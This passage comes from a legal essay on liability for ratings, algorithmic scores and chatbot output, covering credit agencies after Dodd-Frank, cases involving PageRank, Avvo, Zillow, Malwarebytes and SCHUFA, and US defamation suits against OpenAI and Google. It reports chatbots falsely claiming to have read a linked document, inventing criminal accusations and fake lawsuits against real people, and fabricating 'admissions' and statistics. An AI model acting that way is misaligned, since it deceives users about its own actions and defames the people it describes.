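"False warning" is also a misleading name for what Dimitrov and colleagues counted, which was any bond rated BB+ or lower that didn't default within a year. Suppose an agency rates 1,000 bonds BB, each has a 1% chance of defaulting that year, and ten do. The other 990 count as false warnings even if every rating was exactly right. Some of the increase in false warnings therefore follows almost automatically from lower ratings. The results held when the researchers allowed two years for a default and counted only bonds rated B+ or lower, but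 most bonds with those ratings don't default within two years either.

The opposite error, an investment-grade rating on a bond that defaulted within a year, never occurred in the sample, before or after the Act. The study could therefore detect extra caution but had almost no chance of detecting a fall in missed defaults, the improvement Congress wanted. The smaller price reactions are better evidence that downgrades had become less informative, though the change in the share-price reaction was only weakly significant.

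### Was liability the cause?

Recessions make rating agencies cautious even without new liability. When Dimitrov and colleagues ran the same tests around the 2001 recession, they again found lower ratings and more false warnings afterwards. But that time the caution was not linked to Fitch's market share, and share prices reacted to downgrades as much as before. The effect around Dodd-Frank also grew as they moved the assumed starting date from the first bill in July 2009 towards the Act's passage a year later, which a recession alone doesn't easily explain.

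Other parts of the Act are harder to rule out. An exemption from a fair disclosure rule had let companies give rating agencies confidential information without releasing it to the market. Dodd-Frank ended the exemption, and the SEC implemented the change in October 2010. Earlier research had found that rating changes became more informative after the original rule took effect in 2000, so losing the exemption might have made them less informative. The agencies maintained that little would change in practice, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017).

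Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules. When regulations penalise an institution for holding low-rated bonds, a downgrade can force sales and push the price down even if it contains no new information. Removing those regulations would shrink price reactions even if the quality of ratings didn't change. Some of the new rules took effect only near the end of the study period or after it, so this can't fully explain the smaller price reactions.

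*The Game Changer* (2021) gives some support to this explanation. When Moody's and S&P put a company on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, the company often obtained a third rating, usually from Fitch. After Dodd-Frank, companies near that line were less likely to seek a third rating for new bonds. The third rating also had much less effect on borrowing costs, though this does not necessarily mean it had become less accurate. The study treats these changes as a success because the Act had curbed borrowers' strategic use of extra ratings.

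Since the Act applied to every major agency at once, Dimitrov and colleagues had no unaffected agency to use for comparison. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) instead compares low-rated companies with similar unrated ones. The low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, apparently because they feared another downgrade. The comparison makes it less likely that the economy alone caused these cuts, but it does not show whether the companies' ratings were wrong.

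### Fees and reputation

Another view is that liability matters less than who pays for the ratings. Guo cites an estimate that agencies earned 90% to 95% of their revenue from issuers in the decade before the crisis. Agencies had previously sold their ratings to investors, but photocopiers made the reports easy to share. Once issuers were paying, they could shop for the agency that offered the best rating.

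There is good evidence that competition for this business affects ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch gained market share between 1995 and 2006, Moody's and S&P gave higher and less accurate ratings. Fitch's growth made a reputation for accuracy less valuable to them by reducing the profits they could expect from it. Dimitrov and colleagues found that after 2006, ratings were still higher where Fitch was stronger.

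After Dodd-Frank, ratings fell where Moody's and S&P already had the strongest reasons to be careful. They did not change significantly in those competitive industries, where ratings were most inflated and should have fallen most if liability had simply made agencies more honest. The threat of liability seems to have added to the agencies' concern for their reputations rather than offsetting their wish to please issuers. Guo found that investors hardly used section 933, which suggests that any effect came from the threat of lawsuits or SEC penalties rather than from judgments.

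Congress left the issuer-pays system in place. It ordered a study of whether a public body or similar organisation should choose which agency rates each structured product, but no such system existed by April 2014. More outside pressure doesn't always make ratings worse. Dimitrov and colleagues cite research showing that agencies downgraded companies sooner and more accurately after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron scandal.

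### What carries over to other forecasters

The ratings evidence suggests that a forecaster who is liable for only one kind of error will make more of the other kind. American rating agencies faced more legal risk from investors than from borrowers, so they leaned towards pessimism. A chatbot asked about Calder & Pike, the roofer, may have the opposite incentive. The roofer can sue over a false accusation, while a property manager who was falsely reassured must show justified reliance, so it may be legally safer for the chatbot to omit a warning that the evidence supports.

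Dimitrov and colleagues did not test ratings directly against estimated default probabilities, because nobody knows what probability a given grade should represent. An agency can therefore grade more harshly without contradicting anything it has published. But if a chatbot began writing "40%" where its evidence supported 70%, an audit could detect the discrepancy.

AI companies are less likely to refuse as the rating agencies did in 2010. Asset-backed deals needed ratings to close, so the agencies could withhold consent without losing their customers. A company whose chatbot stopped answering questions about roofers might lose users to a competitor. The businesses a chatbot describes also don't usually pay for the description, although a contractor-finding website that earns commissions from roofers has a conflict of interest much like the rating agencies'.

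The study's main limitation for this purpose is that it covers corporate bonds, which agencies were already rating fairly well. It excludes the mortgage securities that failed in the crisis because their market had changed too much for a fair comparison. Liability might do more to improve a source that makes frequent, avoidable mistakes, such as a chatbot that invents court cases.

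## Scores, rankings and labels produced by software

Some of the ratings lawsuits depended on what individual analysts had thought, but when software calculates a score, usually nobody at the company has a view of the person or business being scored. American courts have still called such scores opinions, mainly because people chose what the software should measure and how much weight to give each factor. This reasoning applies better to a company's formula than to the data fed into it, and it hardly applies to software that writes sentences.

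### Page rankings and lawyer scores

Google's PageRank scored a web page partly by the links pointing to it, and links from highly ranked pages counted for more. The company Search King placed clients' advertisements and links on highly ranked sites and charged according to those sites' PageRank. Google lowered the scores of Search King's own sites, saying that selling such links undermined the integrity of its rankings. Search King lost traffic and sued Google for interfering with its customer contracts.

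In January 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma refused to order Google to restore the scores. Samson's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc* recounts that the court held a PageRank to be Google's opinion of how significant a site is for a given search. The court reasoned that every search engine has its own method of judging significance, so no common standard could show that a ranking was false. The court dismissed the case that May, calling the rankings "fundamentally subjective in nature", according to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*.

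Google had conceded that it deliberately set Search King's score below the one its normal algorithm would have produced. The court still found nothing provably false. That finding makes sense if a PageRank means "how important Google considers this site", but not if it means "the number our formula calculated". Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003) quotes Search King's lawyer arguing for the second reading. He asked "how does one 'invent' an opinion?", pointing out that Google had patented PageRank and that its inventors had presented it as truly objective.

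The patent proves little, since someone can invent a new method of forming judgments. The claim of objectivity matters more. An order in a later case, *KinderStart v. Google*, published by Justia, quotes Google's website as promising "no human involvement or manipulation of results". If a company promises this and then adjusts a score by hand, its promise is a statement about its process that can be checked, much like S&P's promise of objective ratings.

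Avvo, a website for finding lawyers, scored lawyers from one to ten. Its formula combined values for a lawyer's experience, disciplinary record, references, awards and other attributes, using weights that Avvo kept secret. John Henry Browne, who had practised for 35 years, received a 5.5, apparently because the state disciplinary authority had recently admonished him. He and another lawyer sued under Washington's consumer protection law. They observed that Avvo had given Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg a lower score than its own chief executive.

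In *Browne et al v. Avvo Inc et al* (2007), Judge Robert Lasnik of the Western District of Washington held that the First Amendment protected Avvo's numerical ratings of lawyers. Applying a test derived from *Milkovich*, he found that nobody could prove a rating true or false. Avvo described its ratings as an "assessment" or "judgment", and Lasnik thought a reasonable person would know that two people could reach very different numbers from the same data. He also considered the number an abstraction, which nobody would read as a claim that Browne actually *is* a 5.5. He ruled this way despite having little respect for the ratings.

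Speakers usually earn protection by disclosing the basis of their opinions. Avvo kept its weights secret, but Lasnik noted that consumers and lawyers could see the underlying information. Someone who thought one admonition shouldn't outweigh 35 years of practice could ignore the 5.5 rating without knowing how Avvo had calculated it.

The lawyers also complained that some profiles misreported bar association records. Lasnik considered that complaint separately and did not call the records opinion. He rejected it because Avvo charged nobody to appear on the site or read it, so the profiles were not "trade or commerce" under the Washington statute, and because the lawyers' lost fees were too remote from any error. He thought a client who hired a disbarred lawyer because of bad data would have been a better plaintiff. The ABA Journal's *Lawyer can't sue over poor Avvo rating and allegedly incorrect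 bar status* describes a later suit that also challenged both a score, in this case 3.1, and an allegedly false bar status, which another judge of the same court dismissed.

### House price estimates

Zillow's "Zestimates" are automated price estimates for about 100 million American properties. Zillow calculates them from public data such as location, tax assessments, number of rooms and recent sales nearby. Nobody inspects the buildings, so the estimates can't account for a new kitchen or a leaking roof. Vipul Patel was asking $1.495 million for his home and believed that a Zestimate of $1,333,350 had deterred buyers. He and other owners asked Zillow to raise or remove their estimates, and sued when it refused.

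In *Patel v. Zillow* (2019), the Seventh Circuit held that Zillow's Zestimates of home values are opinions, so they did not violate an Illinois law against deceptive trade practices. The label was decisive because Zillow calls the figures estimates, including in the product's name, and warns users that it hasn't inspected the property and may be wrong. Quoting an earlier Illinois decision, the court said the law "prohibits deception rather than error".

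A Zestimate is much easier to test than an Avvo score because it can be compared with the price a buyer eventually pays. Zillow reports that half of its estimates are within about 6% of the sale price, though about 15% are off by more than 20%. Patel's Zestimate was 11% below his asking price, which would be an ordinary error by those figures even if the asking price was right. The Seventh Circuit therefore could not have relied on Lasnik's argument that nobody can prove the number wrong. It protected the estimate because Zillow had told people that it could be wrong.

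The court also explained why Zillow shouldn't have to change estimates on request. If the formula overvalues as many homes as it undervalues, owners of undervalued homes will complain and the others will keep quiet. Removing the disputed figures would then leave buyers with a database skewed in the sellers' favour. If the complaining owners were wrong about their homes' value, Zillow would be deleting some of its better estimates.

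This argument applies to requests to override the formula. It is weaker when an owner shows that Zillow has recorded two bathrooms in a house with three, because correcting the record and rerunning the formula should usually improve that estimate. But owners will report a bathroom missing from the record more readily than one recorded by mistake, so even accurate corrections could raise the average estimate. Zillow could reduce that bias by checking records that nobody has complained about.

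A New Jersey federal court also treated Zestimates as opinions in 2019. Goldman welcomed the result in *Another Failed Legal Challenge to Zillow's Zestimate*, but compared Zestimates to astrology and suggested that Zillow could do more to explain their strengths and weaknesses. The comparison is a little unfair because Zillow publishes the Zestimate's median error.

### "Malicious" and "threat"

Malwarebytes and Enigma sell competing programs that detect harmful software. In October 2016 Malwarebytes adopted tougher criteria, and its program began to block two Enigma products as "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs". It later blocked Enigma's web addresses too, with the message "Malicious Website Blocked". Malwarebytes said the products were scareware, which presents harmless files as alarming problems. Enigma sued for false advertising, alleging that Malwarebytes was retaliating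 for a lawsuit against a Malwarebytes affiliate.

In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a trial court's ruling that the labels Malwarebytes's security program gave Enigma's software were opinions. Two of the three judges held that "malicious" and "threat" were factual claims. Judge Clifton reasoned that when a security company's program applies these words, customers take them to identify malware, meaning software written to damage a computer or get into it without permission. Evidence can show whether a program fits that description. Some of Enigma's customers had written to ask why Malwarebytes was detecting its software as malware. The majority considered "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a factual claim.

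Clifton relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Ariix v. NutriSearch*, about a guide to nutritional supplements. The guide's five-star ratings were opinion, even though its publisher claimed to use scientific criteria, because someone had to decide which criteria to consider. The guide also awarded a "Medal of Achievement" to manufacturers that complied with federal manufacturing standards and had their labels certified by a laboratory. Withholding the medal from a company that met both conditions falsely implied that it had not met them.

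Judge Bumatay, dissenting, thought the Malwarebytes labels were opinions, like star ratings. He noted that a US standards agency lists at least 20 definitions of "threat", most of which depend on what counts as harm. Advertising software, for example, tracks people's browsing, but it often comes with free programs whose terms they have accepted, and people disagree about whether that is malicious. A yes-or-no question can still call for an opinion, as when someone asks whether green is the best colour. He added that Malwarebytes had applied "malicious" only to Enigma's websites, not its programs, and that its user guide warned that some "threats" were not malicious. He feared that security companies would now hesitate to warn their customers.

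Bumatay has a good point that "threat" can mean little more than a possible problem, but he is less convincing about "malicious". Any sensible definition of "malicious" includes a program that steals passwords and excludes a calculator, so hard cases don't make the word unverifiable. Both judges treated the labels as Malwarebytes's own statements and attached no importance to the fact that a program had applied them automatically.

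The ruling only allowed Enigma's case to continue. Enigma still had to prove the labels false, and the trial court had yet to decide whether they were commercial speech, as false advertising law requires. Goldman predicted in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* that the trial court would dismiss the case again.

### Credit assessments, stars and autocomplete in Germany

German courts distinguish between the judgment in a credit assessment and the facts it is based on. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, rejected a business owner's attempt to stop a credit bureau from storing an unfavourable assessment of him. Becker (2011), in *Zur Haftung für kreditbeeinträchtigende Bonitätsauskünfte*, explains that the assessment was a value judgment based on correctly described facts, so the owner generally had to tolerate it. Becker thought a claim might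 be possible if the facts were false, or if the assessment was flagrantly harsher than others based on similar facts. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), a state data protection authority, describes the same approach to scores, in which the score as a whole is a value judgment but courts and regulators can check the facts it uses.

German law also restricted the data a scoring formula could use. exali's *Scoring* quotes a statute, since replaced, that allowed credit scoring only with data that a recognised statistical method had shown to be relevant to the predicted behaviour. A borrower could therefore object to an irrelevant criterion even if the data were accurate. American defamation law has no equivalent, because it lets speakers draw foolish conclusions from true facts.

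In a case decided in 2020, a review website used software to sort customer reviews into "recommended" and "currently not recommended" every day, and counted only the recommended ones towards a business's overall stars. On the day in question, a gym near Munich had 25 reviews. The software recommended one, which gave the gym three stars, and set aside 24 older ones that were mostly positive. The Munich appeals court ruled for the gym, reasoning that readers would expect the stars to reflect all the reviews and that the rating therefore rested on a false factual basis. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, 2020) reversed that decision and found no false statement of fact.

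Each review was a genuine input, and the gym objected to the software giving 24 of them a weight of zero. The site displayed all the reviews and their status, so readers could see which ones the star rating excluded. If the site had described the three stars as "the average of 25 reviews", the gym could have complained of a false statement.

The court had reached a different result about Google's autocomplete function, which suggests searches as people type. In May 2010 the founder of a company selling supplements and cosmetics, known in the judgment as R.S., discovered that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and *Betrug* (fraud). He said he had no connection with either. The Cologne appeals court thought the suggestions meant only that other people had searched for the words together or that they appeared together on other sites, which was true.

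In *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), the Bundesgerichtshof held that suggesting "fraud" or "Scientology" when a user typed R.S.'s name amounted to a claim of a factual link between them. The court reasoned that Google designs its suggestions to be useful, and that people expect a suggested word to have some real connection with the name they typed. It also treated the suggestions as Google's own content, because Google's program had processed the search data and joined the words.

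Google was not automatically liable for every harmful suggestion. Its duty generally began once it learned of a violation, because the judges thought that checking all suggestions in advance would make the service unreasonably difficult to run. After a complaint, Google had to prevent the same violation in future. The judges sent R.S.'s case back to the Cologne court to apply that rule.

Even if Google's data on people's past searches was accurate and the formula worked as designed, the result could still be a false statement about R.S. Such a falsehood is hard to describe as an error in either the inputs or the weights.

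### SCHUFA: a score's effect on a decision

European data protection law can restrict a score without classifying it as fact or opinion. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if, for instance, the person explicitly consents, but the law then requires safeguards such as the chance to have a human reconsider the decision.

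SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, produces scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked what data it held about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how its scoring worked, but withheld the exact elements and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held, in case C-634/21, that SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lack legal protection, because the bureau could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated. The ruling depended on how the score affected people, so calling it an opinion or proving it accurate would not have helped SCHUFA.

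German courts have since required claimants to show that someone relied on the score. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) found that a person could not stop a bureau from scoring them without identifying a decision that rested decisively on the score. Another ruling, published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), puts the burden of proof on the person scored. The bureau doesn't have to help, because it has no access to the lender's decision-making either. People who can't get the evidence from the lender are left with much the same gap that the EU court was trying to close.

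British guidance focuses more on how organisations record what their software infers. In guidance on AI and data protection, as revised in March 2023, the UK Information Commissioner says that many AI outputs about people are "statistically informed guesses" and not meant as facts. The Commissioner asks organisations to label them that way in their records, and to note where the data came from and which system made the inference. An organisation that later learns that the input data were wrong, or that a statistical flaw may have affected the result, should record that too. The Commissioner's office began reviewing the guidance after Parliament amended data protection law in June 2025.

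These records would be useful in a dispute. Suppose a letting agent's software infers that a tenant will probably fall behind on rent. An employee who later sees only "payment risk" in the file may read it as the tenant's history. If the file also shows that a model guessed this from two late phone bills, the employee can give it less weight, and the tenant can prove that the bills were somebody else's.

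### Disputing the weights and disputing the inputs

A person can dispute how a formula weighs the data or whether the data are correct. Suppose the contractor-finding website gives Calder & Pike, the roofer, a score of 4 out of 10 based on complaints, years in business and licence status. If the roofer argues that complaints count for too much, it will probably lose in the United States and in Germany, as Browne and the gym did. It has a much stronger case if three of the complaints are about a different company, Calder & Pine.

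In Germany the roofer could then challenge the score itself, because the facts behind it are false. In the United States it would usually do better to sue over the complaints shown on its profile than over the score. If the website showed only the score, the roofer could argue that a 4 falsely implied a bad record. But Lasnik's reasoning suggests that many judges would consider a bare number too abstract to imply anything so specific.

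The weights are easier to challenge if the company has made promises about them. A website that advertises "complaints count for 20% of the score" has made a claim that someone could disprove by examining its code. The weights are also easier to test when the score has a meaning outside the formula. Nobody can check a score of 4 against real events, but if the site gives 500 roofers a 30% chance of losing their licence within a year and only ten lose it, something is wrong with the formula, although this would not show that the 30% was wrong for Calder & Pike.

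Category labels need a cut-off as well as weights. "High-risk contractor" may mean only that a firm scored below 5 on the site's own scale, in which case the roofer is again disputing the website's judgment. "Unlicensed contractor" is a statement of fact even if the same software produced it. "Fraudulent contractor" is closer to "malicious" than to a star rating. A label also hides how close the decision was, since a firm that scored 4.9 gets the same "high-risk" warning as one that scored 0.3. Showing the score beside the label would let the property manager tell them apart.

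The distinction is least useful for a generated sentence. Engineers also call the billions of numbers inside a language model "weights", but training set them automatically, and nobody chose them to express a view about how much complaints should matter. If the chatbot writes "Calder & Pike bills insurers for repairs it never makes", the roofer can respond with its billing records and doesn't have to find fault with those numbers or the training text. Similarly, R.S. could deny the link to fraud without challenging Google's search statistics.

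The inputs still matter when a chatbot answers from documents it has retrieved. If a customer's complaint falsely accused the roofer of insurance fraud and the chatbot repeated it, the website can correct or remove the document. If the complaint was only about slow repairs and the chatbot described it as fraud, the error came from the model, not the document. The roofer is falsely accused either way, but the website would need a record of what the chatbot retrieved to know what to fix.

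When a sentence reports a score, a court might have to treat the report and the score differently. "Our system gives Calder & Pike 4 out of 10" is false if the system gave it 7, even though a score of 4 would have been an opinion. "It is 70% likely that Calder & Pike bills insurers for repairs it never makes" looks like such a report, but the 70% may not come from a defined formula like Avvo's or Zillow's. A company that wanted the protection Zillow received would need to be able to show where the number came from and how often similar estimates had been right.

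## Chatbot output in American defamation cases

AI companies sued for defamation in the United States have mainly argued that warnings and context stop a reasonable reader from taking a chatbot's answer as a statement of fact. They have generally not called the answers opinions. If courts agree with the companies' main argument, the sentence "Calder & Pike bills insurers for repairs it never makes" could support a lawsuit if a newspaper printed it, but not if a chatbot generated it above a small-print warning. A Georgia judge accepted the argument in 2025, in a case with unusually favorable facts for it. A Delaware judge heard the argument in 2026 and declined to rule on it without evidence.

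### *Walters v. OpenAI*

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state over his office's investigation of the foundation. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on the group's board, had seen the press release and wanted a summary of the complaint. He had used ChatGPT for months and knew that it sometimes gave "flat-out fictional" answers.

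OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what Riehl typed. He first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new chat and pasted only a link, and ChatGPT correctly replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When he entered the link again, ChatGPT replied that it had reviewed the document, and it described a lawsuit accusing an unnamed treasurer of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl asked again whether ChatGPT could read the link. It answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host who bills himself as "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights".

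Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT then supplied the full text of a complaint in a nonexistent case called *Gottlieb v. Walters*, including claims that Walters had manipulated bank statements. Riehl looked up the case number and found that it belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation and the supposed plaintiff, who told him the story was "completely made up". Riehl never published it.

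He had received several warnings. A notice at sign-up told users that ChatGPT might generate incorrect information. The terms of use, which he had accepted twice, advised users to check its output, if necessary by having a person review it. A line below the text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." When he asked about news coverage of the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit.

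Walters sued in June 2023. OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* reports that the company suggested its outputs could never really be factual assertions, because they are "probabilistic". But how a program produces a sentence does not determine what the sentence means. Riehl saw a flat accusation on his screen, with no probabilities attached. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, and the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons.

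In May 2025, with the evidence in, she ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, any one of which would have been enough.

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's answer that way. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists the circumstances she relied on. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link, and the lawsuit was too recent to be in its training data. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about errors. He also had the real complaint, and he worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

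Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason as finding that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output was stating actual facts "without attempting to verify it". This wording is a little odd, because people verify statements that they take as factual claims that might be true. Readers of an obvious parody don't check whether the events happened.

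She also found that Riehl didn't believe the accusation, but the evidence was mixed. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he "knew something was off" and that parts of the output were "nonsensical". Walters quoted him calling it "very convincing" and testifying that "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl had at one point wondered whether ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit in files that weren't public. He soon realised that ChatGPT was not summarising the document he had sent, but took longer to rule out that Walters was an embezzler. A judge deciding a case without a trial is supposed to view disputed facts in favour of the side opposing the motion, so this finding looks like the weakest part of the ruling.

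Walters did not show that OpenAI was at fault, because he had no evidence of what a careful publisher in its position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that every large language model makes such errors and that the company led the industry in reducing them. Walters called no expert to rebut this. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public" that invents false statements about people. Cason replied that this would be strict liability rather than negligence, because OpenAI would be liable for every mistake, however careful it had been.

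A better-prepared plaintiff could have asked the narrower question of whether OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT to keep refusing requests to read linked documents. This version had no internet access, so any output saying it had read one was false. It had refused the first time Riehl pasted the link. An expert might have been able to answer the question.

Cason also found that Walters was a public figure who had to prove actual malice. Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings proved it, since a company that constantly tells people its product makes things up must know that it does. He compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". He also cited the remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

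Actual malice concerns the particular statement, which weakens this argument. If 5% of a chatbot's claims are false and the developer knows it, the developer still has reason to think that any one claim is probably true. The argument would be stronger for a type of answer that the developer knows is nearly always false, such as a summary of a link the model can't open. Walters presented no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received was probably false.

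Walters could not recover damages. He agreed at his deposition that he was not claiming to have been harmed, and he had told friends that the media attention was "huge". He could not get punitive damages, partly because he had never asked for a retraction, as Georgia law requires. He instead sought presumed damages, which a court can award without proof of harm. He argued that an accusation sent to one reader deserved no more protection than the Supreme Court had given the credit report sent to five subscribers. Cason thought the accusation touched on a matter of public concern, so presumed damages also required actual malice.

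Eric Goldman calls the *Walters* lawsuit "terrible" on his blog and concludes that it offers only limited lessons. He notes that if the disclaimers are enough by themselves, "this litigation genre is moot." He also doubts that care should be measured by industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard it has to meet. *Walters* is a trial court ruling, so judges elsewhere can ignore it, though defendants have been quick to cite it.

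### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, discovered in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, after he posted again, the employee emailed him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini product that month. Starbuck sent two written notices, dated July 31 and August 12, 2025, which reached Google's legal department.

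Starbuck sued over 22 statements that he said Google's AI tools generated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. According to these statements, he had criminal convictions, had been accused of sexual assault, had abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist and had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. He alleged that the tools had also invented sources for their claims. Google did not contend that any of the statements were true.

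In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks whether success is possible, which is an easier test to meet than the federal one. Starbuck had not proved anything, and Adams wrote that she was not endorsing his version of events.

Adams also did not decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as a statement of fact. For its motion, Google assumed that AI output "can be defamatory" and argued instead that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Adams analysed the case on that assumption without deciding whether it was correct.

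Google relied on *Walters* for its argument about publication, reading the case to require both that a reasonable reader could have taken the statement as fact and that the actual reader believed it. Adams rejected the second requirement because Delaware law doesn't require a plaintiff to show that a recipient believed the statement. She did not reject the first, but noted that Cason had decided it only after the parties had gathered evidence about what Riehl knew and saw. She held that plaintiffs don't need that kind of detail to begin a lawsuit.

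She likewise declined Google's request to take judicial notice of the disclaimers, which would have meant accepting their contents without formal proof. She could not tell which warnings had appeared, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. Google can raise the point again with evidence.

Starbuck also had to show that someone had received the statements. He described two people who had asked him about things they had read, and he alleged that Google's AI had produced output saying it had sent false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a chatbot he accused of constant lying. Adams thought it at least possible that the software kept track of its users and had reported the number correctly.

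His most striking evidence of actual malice also came from the AI, which had allegedly admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called this theory, the unusual one that Calvert discussed, "sensational". She let it stand because she could not rule out, without evidence, that the AI understood its own design. The theory seems unlikely to survive a trial on its own, because a chatbot can make up an admission as easily as it can make up a criminal conviction. Similarly, a precise number of users in a chatbot's answer is not evidence that anyone counted them.

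The notices are much stronger evidence. A newspaper usually learns of an error after it has printed the story, and courts generally judge its fault as of publication. But a chatbot generates a new answer each time someone asks, so a company can publish a falsehood again after receiving a complaint about it. Starbuck's second notice arrived two days before the first statement he sued over and more than two months before the last.

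To win, Starbuck will still have to prove actual malice by the people responsible for the output. Adams had not seen the notices and didn't know which statements they mentioned. She held only that they might have listed the same 22 claims and might have reached staff who could have acted. She also would not rule out that Google's lawyers were among the people responsible. The biggest difference between Starbuck's lawsuit and Walters's is that Walters never told OpenAI about the error before suing.

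The two rulings therefore conflict less than the headlines suggested. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, then lost on the evidence 16 months later.

### Wolf River, Keene and immunity

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have a better case than either man. It alleges that Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above some search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. According to the complaint, the sources the summary cited didn't support this claim. Quinn Emanuel notes that customers cancelled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that the company is seeking between $110 million and $210 million. The cancellations suggest that some readers took the statement as fact. Unless a court finds that Wolf River is a public figure, the company will need to prove only negligence to recover its actual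 losses. The case, *LTL LED v. Google*, spent months in federal court until a judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television series, sued Google over AI Overviews that allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Mealey's *Google* (2026), a legal news report, records that Google made the disclaimer argument in January, telling the court that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts. In September, despite this argument, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of the case proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene filed a new complaint on October 14 alleging that false statements were still appearing in late September, long after he had reported them. One of the earlier summaries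 allegedly attributed the life sentence to Wikipedia, whose article did not mention one. Readers would probably take "according to Wikipedia" as a factual claim.

Other disputes have ended without a ruling on these questions. Microsoft's Bing merged the biographies of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, joining them with the word "however". In October 2024 a court sent the educator's lawsuit to arbitration. Starbuck also sued Meta over its chatbot, and the company settled in August 2025, reportedly agreeing to hire him as a consultant on political bias.

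Section 230 immunity, which covers only content provided by someone else, has played little part in these cases so far. OpenAI did not invoke it in its summary judgment brief, and Google did not rely on it in its motion against Starbuck. Quinn Emanuel still calls its application to generated text unsettled. A company's argument for immunity would be strongest if its chatbot had copied a defamatory sentence word for word from a website, and weakest if the chatbot had invented the accusation. Summaries that alter the meaning of a real source fall in between, though the *Bouck* ruling on Meta's advertising tool suggests that a company would not be immune for the part its own software added.

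### Does a general warning change a specific sentence?

OpenAI's argument starts from the settled rule that courts read statements in context. ChatGPT's answers come with a warning that they may be wrong. A reader who has seen the warning knows that any answer could be false and so, OpenAI argues, can't reasonably take it as stating actual facts. The rule about context is sound, and many users have presumably seen some warning. The harder step is concluding that a statement isn't a factual claim because it could be false.

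In most of the precedents OpenAI cited, the caution concerned the disputed claim itself. In one, the speaker had used wording such as "could" and "we believe". In another, a business bureau had merely advised caution in dealing with a charity. Walters argued that none of them protected a flat accusation accompanied by a generic warning. He also cited a Georgia ruling, *Smith v. Stewart*. Under that ruling, even labelling a book "fiction", a much stronger disclaimer than a warning that output "may" be inaccurate, doesn't prevent a libel claim if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing a real person.

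A general warning also gives readers very little information. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims about roofers, of which 50 are false, and the same warning appears beneath all of them. A property manager who reads the warning learns only that some of the claims are false. She can't tell whether the accusation against Calder & Pike is one of them, and a 95% chance that it's true would be enough for most people to hire someone else.

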